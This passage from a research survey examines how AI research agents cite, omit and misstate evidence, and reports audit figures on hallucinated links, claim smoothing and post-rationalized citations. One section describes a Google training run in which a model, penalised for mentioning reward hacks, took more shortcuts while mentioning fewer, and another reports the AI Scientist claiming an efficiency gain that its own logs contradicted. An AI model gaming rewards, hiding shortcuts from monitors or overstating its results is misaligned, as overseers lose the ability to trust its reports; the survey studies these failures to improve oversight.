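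Rasheed and colleagues argue that even with better models, readers of a correct report will still need to know which source supports which claim. This is a good reason to keep the links between sources and claims, but it does not show that the links would be reliable. A model has to rate how strongly each source supports a claim, and people and models often disagree about support. In the DeepTRACE audit, the correlation between a language model's judgements and human ones was 0.62 on 100 cases.

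### How finely a citation can point

A citation links part of a report to a source. The linked part can be a paragraph, a sentence, a single claim or a phrase, and the link can point to a whole document, a page or a passage. More specific links usually make checking quicker because the reader has less text to search.

The most common kind of citation links to a document, which leaves the reader with the most work. SpheriCity links to pages instead. Each answer gives a title and page number, and clicking on a citation opens the original text. The tool covers 36 reports totaling about 2,800 pages, so a reader with only a report's title would have to search some 65 to 100 pages.

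At the passage level, the tool stores or highlights the exact words. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, returns references that identify the source text down to the character. The excerpt in a source node of Rasheed and colleagues' graph has a similar purpose, and it also preserves the evidence if the web page later changes.

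The report end of a citation often gets less attention. Models commonly put one citation after several sentences, and the reader has to guess how many of them it covers. Onweller and colleagues' software treats it as covering all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage. A tool can remove the guesswork by citing each claim separately. "Later starts give pupils more sleep and better grades" would then have S1 and S2 after "more sleep", and S1 alone after "better grades". With phrase-level links, clicking on "better grades" would open the sentence in S1 that reports the grades. This is especially useful for a sentence with several figures, because each may come from a different passage.

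Fine-grained links also have a drawback, since a passage can mislead without its context. The sentence "grades rose in the late-start group" gives a different impression if the next sentence says that they rose just as much in the other group. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked extracted snippets against the full documents for this problem. The snippets failed the check 3.8% of the time in one open research system and 6.4% in another, so the problem seems real but fairly small. Showing a few surrounding sentences would probably reduce it.

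Designers can also reduce citation errors by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, supply the citation details. A model that writes a page number itself can get it wrong or invent it. SpheriCity's developers saved the page number with each passage when they prepared the documents, and the number stays with the passage through the search. They acknowledge that this reduces the risk of false references but does not remove it. In their published prompt, they still instruct the model to write the file name and page number in its answer. A stricter design would have the model output only a passage's identifier and let ordinary software fill in those details.

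Another pattern is to quote before writing. The tool first selects the passages it will rely on, and the writer model works from those exact words instead of a summary. Hirsch and colleagues tried a version of this on AI-Q, an open research system from the chip company Nvidia. They replaced its main agent's usual notes with snippets of the sources those notes cited. On 50 questions, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, while the score for overall quality stayed about the same. The standard errors for recall were around four points, so the recall gain is less certain than the precision gain.

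### Links that lead nowhere

The best-known audit of AI citations is now mostly of historical interest. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

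AI search engines were wrong over 60% of the time, according to Nolan (2025) in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*. eWeek's *Musk's Grok 3 '94% Inaccurate'* (2025) reports error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some tools made up links or cited copies of articles on other sites. The paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than the free ones.

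These figures measure how well tools identify the source of a quotation, which is a different task from citing a source that supports a claim. A tool could fail this test and still cite its sources correctly when it answers a question.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, studied dead links on a larger scale, mostly with models from 2025. When a link did not work, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. Across ten systems, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links did not work, and between 3.0% and 13.3% of all links counted as hallucinated. Google's deep research agent, then based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate on both measures. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of links were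 dead, but most of those had once worked.

The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved would count as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds for other reasons, but this error inflates them. Still, when every dead link from a model is missing from the archive, as with GPT-4.1, the model is probably generating addresses instead of copying them from search results.

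Software can largely solve this problem because it can check whether a page exists without judging its content. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own citations. The share of links confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By another count in the same paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were hallucinated after correction. The checker could not classify 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked it, but most of those links worked in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

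### Sources that do not support the claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) set out a common method. A language model extracts each statement with its cited web address and merges duplicates. Software downloads the page, and the model then decides, yes or no, whether the text supports the statement. Citation accuracy is based on these answers.

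DeepTRACE used its two matrices to audit the public versions of several tools as of 27 August 2025. It used 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, tested agents from 2025 on investment research. They had each agent write reports on large US companies, modelled on professional analysts' reports, and checked every claim against the pages it cited. They also quote results from DeepResearch Bench, so three audits of agents from the same developers can be compared.

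| Agent | *DeepResearch Bench* | *DeepTRACE* | *Deep FinResearch Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | 75.6% |
| Grok | 83.6% | not tested | 53.2% |

The first two columns give the share of citations that support their claims, and the last gives the share of claims that their cited pages support. OpenAI's agent gets similar results in all three, but Perplexity's goes from best to mediocre. The agents did not always use the same models, and the questions differed a great deal. About four fifths of the claims in the finance reports were numerical, and every agent's cited pages supported a smaller share of these than of the descriptive claims.

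Scores also depend on how a study treats pages it cannot read. DeepTRACE left out the roughly 15% of pages that its software could not open. Haque and colleagues kept unverifiable claims in the total, and these made up 13.1% of Gemini's claims. Leaving them out would raise Gemini's score from 69.6% to about 80%.

Some of DeepTRACE's figures also look odd. Its table gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3%, while its text says 40.3%. DeepTRACE also reports that listed sources failed to support 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements, but that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate. Both figures can be true only if most of the accurate citations belong to statements that the audit considered irrelevant. Individual percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that a substantial share of citations failed in every audit.

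Onweller and colleagues published a newer audit in May 2026, covering 14 models with web search, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They scored each citation separately on whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the facts. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39–77% of the time. We would expect this if search is good at finding the right topic and the writing model is worse at keeping to what the page says.

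Some newer models scored lower on support than earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 58.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. All of these figures may be somewhat too low, because the method applies a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

Cited pages supported a smaller share of the facts when models were allowed to search more. With at most two tool calls, the pages supported about 80% of the facts for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. With up to 150 calls, support fell to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Opus 4.6, although nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they combine many sources. Longer research may also lead to more ambitious claims, which are harder to support.

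A well-written report can also have hardly any usable citations. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source agents and gave all of them very low scores for citation integrity. Smolagents Open Deep Research got the best overall scores for factuality, writing and reasoning but only 4.78 for citations, mainly because it rarely linked claims to particular sources. Its reports may well have been the most accurate of the three, but they were very hard to check.

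### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A yes-or-no test of each citation can miss an overstated conclusion. C2 passes because S1 and S3 both report better grades, even though S2, which the report cites for a different claim, found no change. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. A smoothed claim is a conclusion based on several pieces of evidence. It has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

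Their audit, from October 2026, covers newer models than the others. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searches all the report's cited documents for support, and a "skeptic" agent searches the same documents for limits and counterevidence. The system groups the findings by topic, and a language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or more means severe smoothing. The results below are for 65 questions from ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets.

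| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

One typical smoothed claim was that three techniques together would let AI models grow without becoming much slower. Each technique had reduced costs in some setting, but none of the cited evidence came from a test of all three together. Other claims turned a result from one setup into a general rule, as C3 does, or used words such as "definitively proves".

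The scores depend heavily on judgement. Two people who scored 73 of the claims gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. When the model gave a claim 3 or more, one of these people agreed 62% of the time. The percentages in the table may therefore be too high, though the gap between Gemini and the GPT models is too large to dismiss easily. The percentages also cannot be compared directly with citation accuracy, because Singha Roy and colleagues looked only at conclusions, where overstatement is most likely.

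None of these audits fully tests whether the sources are good evidence. The August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found that no benchmark checked the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

### Where the errors enter

Most audits examine only the finished report, so they give developers little idea of what to fix. Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors back through three open systems. On 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

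The method compares what each agent wrote with what it had received from earlier agents. It labels a sentence a hallucination if those inputs do not fully support it. Otherwise, it checks for citation mistakes, such as relying on an uncited note, leaving out the citation or citing only some of the necessary sources. To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the method checks the agent that wrote it, then the agent that supplied the information, and so on until it finds a mistake or reaches an original document. On a sample of 50 sentences, its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

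In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the main agent that assembles the report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal numbers of its notes, which are useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and its errors were mostly hallucinations. It often invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

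Earlier stages also made mistakes, despite the orchestrator's large share. AI-Q's researcher agents, which write notes on several documents at once, made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Many of their sentences never reached the final report. The tracing method also stops at the last agent that made a mistake, so it can miss an earlier error in the same sentence. Agents that summarised a single document had much lower error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9%, so the risk seems to come from combining documents.

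Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall by about five points, roughly as much as giving it source snippets did. But fixing the final stage would not be enough if the agent never read the sources properly. Singha Roy and colleagues found that on ResearcherBench, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the pages it didn't open, Luna relied on search-result excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. An excerpt that short may include a study's main result but not its limitations.

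They then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. This also suggests another interpretation of Onweller and colleagues' finding that support falls as searching increases. A tool may do better to read fewer documents in full than to collect excerpts from many.

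## Whether the displayed trail is how the conclusion was reached

Most citation audits compare a finished claim with its source, which does not show whether the source helped produce the claim. In the school example, the model may have picked up during training that later starts improve grades, written C2 from memory and then looked for a study to cite. S1 supports C2 whether or not the model used it to write C2. Faithfulness means that the displayed trail matches the process that produced the conclusion, so the citation of S1 is faithful only if S1 influenced what the tool wrote.

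### Correct and faithful citations

Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean that a cited document supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this correctness. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers with the help of documents from a search.) For a citation to be faithful, the model must also have retrieved the document, and the document must have had a causal effect on the statement.

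Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and another is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from what it learned in training and then cites the first document because it matches the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization. It can also produce a wrong citation, for instance when the model cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it. Readers can spot that mistake, but they cannot tell a faithful citation of the first document from a post-rationalized one, because both answers look the same.

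Some tools write an answer and then find citations for it, as Claude's Research mode does with its CitationAgent. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. A model that cites sources as it writes is more likely to cite them faithfully, but isn't guaranteed to.

Faithfulness is hard to observe, but researchers can test its consequences. If someone edits S1 so that grades fell, a tool that depended on S1 should drop C2 or find other evidence for it. Adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues ran this second test on Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it real users' questions that had answers in Wikipedia, with five Wikipedia passages for each.

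The researchers let the model answer normally. They then took a short statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without any context to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage for that statement, they treated this as a sign of post-rationalization.

| Passage with the added words | Question–answer pairs | Altered passages cited |
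|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| Relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated its original statement in only 63–70% of cases. For random passages, it cited the altered passage in 12% of those cases (116 of 936).

The abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too strong, because the 57% is a share of deliberately altered passages, not of the citations the model normally produces. A relevant passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" could also look like a genuine answer, and the model may have read and used the added words. That is a less likely explanation for the 12% result for random passages. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion does not change how the model reaches its answer.

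The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a source, but it covers only one model from 2024 and doesn't show how often this happens in current research tools. The model could probably answer many of the questions from memory. A research agent reporting on a study published last month can't do that, so its citations may be faithful more often.

### Recorded and narrated trails

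A recorded trail is a log that ordinary software writes as events happen. It can include the text of each query, the address of each page and when the tool opened it, and the code that ran and its output. A narrated trail is the model's own account of what it did and why, such as its written reasoning or its explanation for dropping a source.

Suppose the school report included the sentence "I compared S1 and S2 and found S1 more reliable." If the log shows that the tool never opened S2, the sentence is false or at best rests on a search excerpt. If the tool opened both studies, the sentence may be true, but the log cannot confirm that it compared them. Recorded trails are therefore better for disproving an account than for proving one. For example, Singha Roy and colleagues established that Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited by comparing its citations with its actions.

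Some parts of a trail are easy to misclassify. A log of the model's reasoning is reliable evidence that the model wrote those words, but not that they are true. A citation placed by the model belongs to the narrated trail, even though it looks like data. If software instead carries a passage's identifier from the search to the report, the record shows that the passage reached the writer model, but not that it shaped the sentence.

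*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) proposes a way to keep these categories separate. Its prototype displays a conversation beside the model's reasoning, and its design would let users move from an answer to a stage of reasoning, then to a source passage and any tool results. Each kind of evidence would have its own label. If a layer is missing, the interface should show that it is missing and stop, rather than have a model generate something that looks like a measurement.

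The displayed trail is often incomplete. According to Conklin and North, OpenAI's developer interface offers summaries of a model's reasoning but hides the text itself, while Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the text. Details can be lost when a model writes out its reasoning, and again when that text is summarized.

### How well written reasoning reflects the process

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps often improve the answer, but a model may also write reasons for an answer it would have given anyway. Earlier research that Wallat and colleagues summarise found that models relied heavily on their written steps for some tasks but produced them as after-the-fact explanations for others. Conklin and North cite evidence that written explanations can omit things that influenced the answer, and conclude that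 researchers need to test each model and task separately.

Such tests usually change one thing and look for an effect. A tester could delete the step "S1 is the stronger study" and have the model continue from there. If the conclusion stays the same across repeated runs, the step probably had little effect on it. A single run proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Conklin and North make this point about edits to a conversation, where two continuations may differ because of chance or other changes in the text.

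Training can make what a model writes less faithful to what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacks", or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not produce a released model.

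During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

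The 61% refers to wording, not to the number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning. At the end of training, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor, but it had become a poor guide to whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution seems sensible for research tools, because rewarding displayed reasoning for looking careful may produce reasoning that only looks careful, although Google's run did not test this.

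Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability created after the model's release. A high score shows that a model would be better able to misrepresent its reasoning, not that it does so.

Other models may do more of their work without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report, which relies on The Information, that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for working outside the usual sequence of steps. If the report is right, even a completely accurate chain of thought from such a model would cover less of the process.

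Researchers can also measure activity inside a model, but these measurements do not yet give readers a practical alternative. Conklin and North point out that a feature can be active inside the model without contributing to the answer. They also cite CHIVE, a study in which the interpretability techniques tested did not help agents predict how a model would behave under different conditions.

For now, narrated reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. If a model writes that S2 contradicts C2 and then leaves S2 out of its discussion of grades, a checker has found something worth following up. A checker learns much less from reasoning that contains no such remark.

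### The AI Scientist's efficiency claim

The AI Scientist's paper on training efficiency shows what a recorded trail can add. The experiment described earlier was meant to reduce the computation needed for training but increased it, and the paper still claimed better efficiency based on higher accuracy. Rasheed and colleagues, who take the case from an independent evaluation of the system, report that the agent had run benchmarks and collected figures on both accuracy and computation.

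Rasheed and colleagues break this kind of failure into three steps. The plan simplifies the objective, the evaluation uses the simplified measure, and the reviewer checks the write-up without comparing the evidence with the original objective. Such a reviewer can confirm that a paper's methods match its results and still miss that accuracy is the wrong measure for a claim about cost.

Different trails would have given a checker different chances of catching the error:

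| Trail | What a checker could find |
|---|---|
| Link from the claim to the accuracy figures | The figures are real but do not measure cost |
| The model's account of its reasoning | The switch to accuracy, if the model mentioned it |
| Log of the benchmark results | The increase in cost, if the checker looks for it |
| Benchmark results next to the original objective | The increase in cost beside the instruction to reduce it |

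A careful reader of the paper alone could object that higher accuracy does not mean lower cost, but only the log of results showed that the cost had risen. Recording the figure was not enough, since the AI Scientist had collected it and wrote the paper anyway. Rasheed and colleagues therefore want a chain that links the objective to the chosen measures and to the decision to accept the result. A simple program could then flag the claim if the new cost was not lower than the old one.

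This works only if the system saves the objective before the results come in and does not let the agent change it later. Otherwise, the agent could replace "reduce computation" with "improve accuracy" and pass the check. The same comparison would expose the cross-validation error described earlier, in which the plan included several values of *k* but the final program in effect tested only one.

Rasheed and colleagues attribute both failures largely to memory. The requirements exist only as text in the prompt, and after many steps the model may no longer attend to them. If so, asking the model to explain its reasoning would not have helped much, because it could describe its work accurately without mentioning the requirements it had missed.

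### Proofs that stand however a model found them

In mathematics, a conclusion can be secure even if the account of how someone reached it is false. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer program such as Lean usually does the checking. A model could find a proof by guesswork and then invent a story about how it did so, and the proof would be just as valid.

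Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI produced in 11 days, has 13 million lines, but nobody has to read them all because a computer checks the proof. Other people can repeat the check, though they may need a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes how its author ran out of memory trying to check the Fermat proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

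The computer checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena gives this example, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. It is more dangerous for the formal statement to be weaker than the intended theorem, because the proof may pass and people may believe that it establishes more than it does.

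An expert can spot the problem with zero at a glance, but other statements are far longer. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. In mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the list's 26 exceptional groups. The author thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

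Sometimes the formal statement is clearly a different theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

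Designers can avoid this by giving each check its own label. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that separately records whether a run finished, whether another model accepted the argument, whether the formal check passed, whether the formal statement matches the intended one and where the work came from. Before attempting a proof, the system checks the formal statement for added assumptions, missing cases and weaker conclusions. It then locks the statement so that no later change can make the problem easier unnoticed. Saving the objective would have protected the AI Scientist's experiment in much the same way.

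OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists was a public test of this kind of checking. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five experts examined the proof, and in early November Douglas and colleagues reported that they were checking whether its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Later that month, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

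The formal statement was at first a little too weak to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

Even when a proof's validity does not depend on its origin, readers need to know whose ideas it uses so they can give credit and find related work. A list of the papers that a system opened would help only in part, because a model can also draw on papers it was trained on, and a log of its actions does not record those.

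### Reviews that depend on how a tool chose its sources

A reader cannot judge the balance of evidence in a literature review from the cited studies alone, so its conclusion depends heavily on the process behind it. Suppose there are ten studies of school start times and a report accurately cites three, all of which found better grades. What a reader can infer about the other seven depends on how the tool chose those three.

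If the tool picked three studies at random, it would get three positive ones 70% of the time when nine of the ten studies are positive:

(9/10) × (8/9) × (7/8) = 0.70

If only five are positive, the probability is about 8%:

(5/10) × (4/9) × (3/8) ≈ 0.083

Three positive studies would then be about 8.4 times as likely in the first case as in the second, which is fairly good evidence that most of the research is positive. But if the tool had already settled on C2 and searched until it found three studies that agreed, it would find three positive studies in both cases, so the citations would provide no evidence about which case is true. Real tools don't follow either procedure exactly, but post-rationalization brings a review closer to searching until enough studies agree.

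Statistical results are somewhere between proofs and reviews. With the data and code, anyone can recompute a result, however an agent arrived at it. But suppose the agent ran 20 independent analyses of an effect that does not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. It would have a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it reported only that analysis, recomputing the result would reproduce the error, but readers could detect the problem from a log of all 20 analyses.

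Rasheed and colleagues list evidence selection among the steps that often cannot be audited afterwards. They also point to DeepTRACE's finding that research agents often give strongly one-sided and overconfident answers to questions on debated issues. The agents may have searched for only one side, or found both and written about one. A reader cannot tell which happened from the finished answers, but could from records of the searches and notes.

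The AI Scientist also made a claim that depended almost entirely on a search. It presented micro-batching, a standard technique that processes training data in very small groups, as a new idea. Rasheed and colleagues blame simple keyword searches that did not connect different terms for the same thing. This error could happen even if every source in the paper's bibliography was accurate. A specialist who saw the list of queries could have noticed that the usual term was missing.

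## What was searched for, left out or contradicted

A report with sound citations can still mislead, because readers can open the sources it cites but no citation points them to what it leaves out. If the school report dropped C3, its unsupported claim about all schools, its four remaining citations would be accurate and both remaining claims would have support. Yet it would still say that grades rise and omit S2's contrary result, even though it cites S2 for sleep.

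### Four kinds of omission

A finding can disappear at several stages, and each stage needs its own record.

| What happened | In the school example | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never searched for | Every query asked about the benefits of later starts | The full list of queries |
| Searched for and not found | A query for studies with no effect on grades returned nothing relevant | The query, the date, the place searched and the results |
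| Found and discarded | The tool read S2's result on grades and dropped it | A list of unused findings, with reasons |
| Found and blended into a vague average | The report mentions "some possible academic benefit" | Each study's result on its own line |

A failed search can be informative if it was thorough. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a study finding no effect exists. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a study, finding none lowers the probability that one exists to about 9%. If the search had only a 20% chance, the probability falls only to about 44%. If a report leaves out the failed search, readers can't tell these cases apart.

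A subagent may drop a finding without deciding to. For example, one with a subtask about sleep may leave grades out of its notes. A log of opened pages would still list S2 as read and used, so the record has to cover findings as well as documents.

### How often answers leave out the other side

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured one-sidedness using the debate questions in their audit, which came from ProCon, a nonpartisan website about contested issues. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral towards the view implied by the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that view and one against it. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if its tone got the top score for confidence.

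| Agent (August 2025) | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Copilot's results show that cautious wording does not guarantee coverage of both sides. Long reports can pass the test easily, since one opposing statement is enough and GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements. The test also penalizes tools for answering the question as asked, since someone who asks why renewables cannot replace fossil fuels has requested one side. More worryingly, GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" wording of the same debate, which suggests that the wording determined the side.

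Newer research examines conflicts among sources that a tool has already retrieved. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a correctness check. In 32 answers (12.5%), the sources disagreed and the answer did not acknowledge it. The audit stopped checking each answer at its first failure, and 112 answers had already failed checks on citations and independence. The rate among the 144 that reached the conflict check was therefore 22%.

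Models often blend conflicting results even when they are told about the conflict. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models biomedical questions, each with two to four study abstracts. In 780 cases, the studies conflicted and expert reviewers had judged one conclusion clearly better supported. When told that the studies conflicted and instructed to choose a main conclusion, the models matched the reviewers' choice in only 4% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. An automated diagnosis attributed 69% of the failures to not favoring any conclusion and only 1.5% to misunderstanding the evidence.

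Rasheed and colleagues blame vague summaries on retrieval systems that average contradictory passages. But the models in the biomedical test received the abstracts directly, so averaging can also happen when a model writes the answer. The test may understate what current tools can do, because several models ran with little or no reasoning before answering. Hedging may also be sensible when the only evidence is four abstracts.

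Telling a model to be balanced does not seem to help much. In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote short reports on 100 contested topics from passages that disagreed. The researchers measured the share of claims that some passages supported and others contradicted (lower is better). Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts lowered it from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini but raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. The measure may penalise good reporting, though. "S1 found better grades, but S2 found no change" can count as two contested claims, even though it describes the conflict well.

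Showing a model specific conflicts between its answer and the sources worked better than a general instruction to consider the evidence. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions that invite common misconceptions, check the answers for conflicts with the sources, and then answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% with the general instruction alone.

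### Search logs and the PRISMA diagram

Systematic reviews, which are common in medicine, offer a model for recording a search. The reviewers decide in advance where to search and which studies qualify. PRISMA, a guideline for reporting such reviews, asks them to publish their search strategies and a flow diagram of what happened to the records they found. With invented numbers, the diagram for the school question might contain these stages:

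| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Returned by all searches | 600 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 450 |
| Left after screening titles and abstracts | 30 |
| Read in full (two were behind paywalls) | 28 |
| Used in the report | 4 |

The diagram would also list the reasons for excluding the other 24 records the tool read. "No comparison group" is a good reason, while "found no effect" would be a warning sign. But S2 would be among the four records used, so the diagram would not show that the result on grades is missing.

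A research agent often changes its criteria as it works, so a diagram made afterwards could make an improvised search look systematic. To prevent this, the tool could save its criteria before searching, record any later changes and have ordinary software count the records. It could also group the queries by purpose, so a reader sees "searches for contrary findings: 0" without reading 80 queries.

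A log of open questions would help a research tool report searches that found nothing. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. It marks each question as open, partially answered or resolved, and records the source and history of each entry. A research tool could list a question such as "Does any study find no change in grades?" as still open in its final report. Such a log can still contain mistakes and miss problems. An audit of ProReviewer found that the cited log entries supported 98.3% of its review points, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper under review. The agent caught only 27% of the logical errors that researchers had planted in papers, though the best competing system caught 21%.

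*Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the agent must file a conflict record whenever its sources disagree and cover these conflicts in its final summary. The rule depends on the agent noticing the conflicts. In the biomedical test, models mistook 35% of the real conflicts for differences that the study conditions could explain.

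### Evidence tables and competing hypotheses

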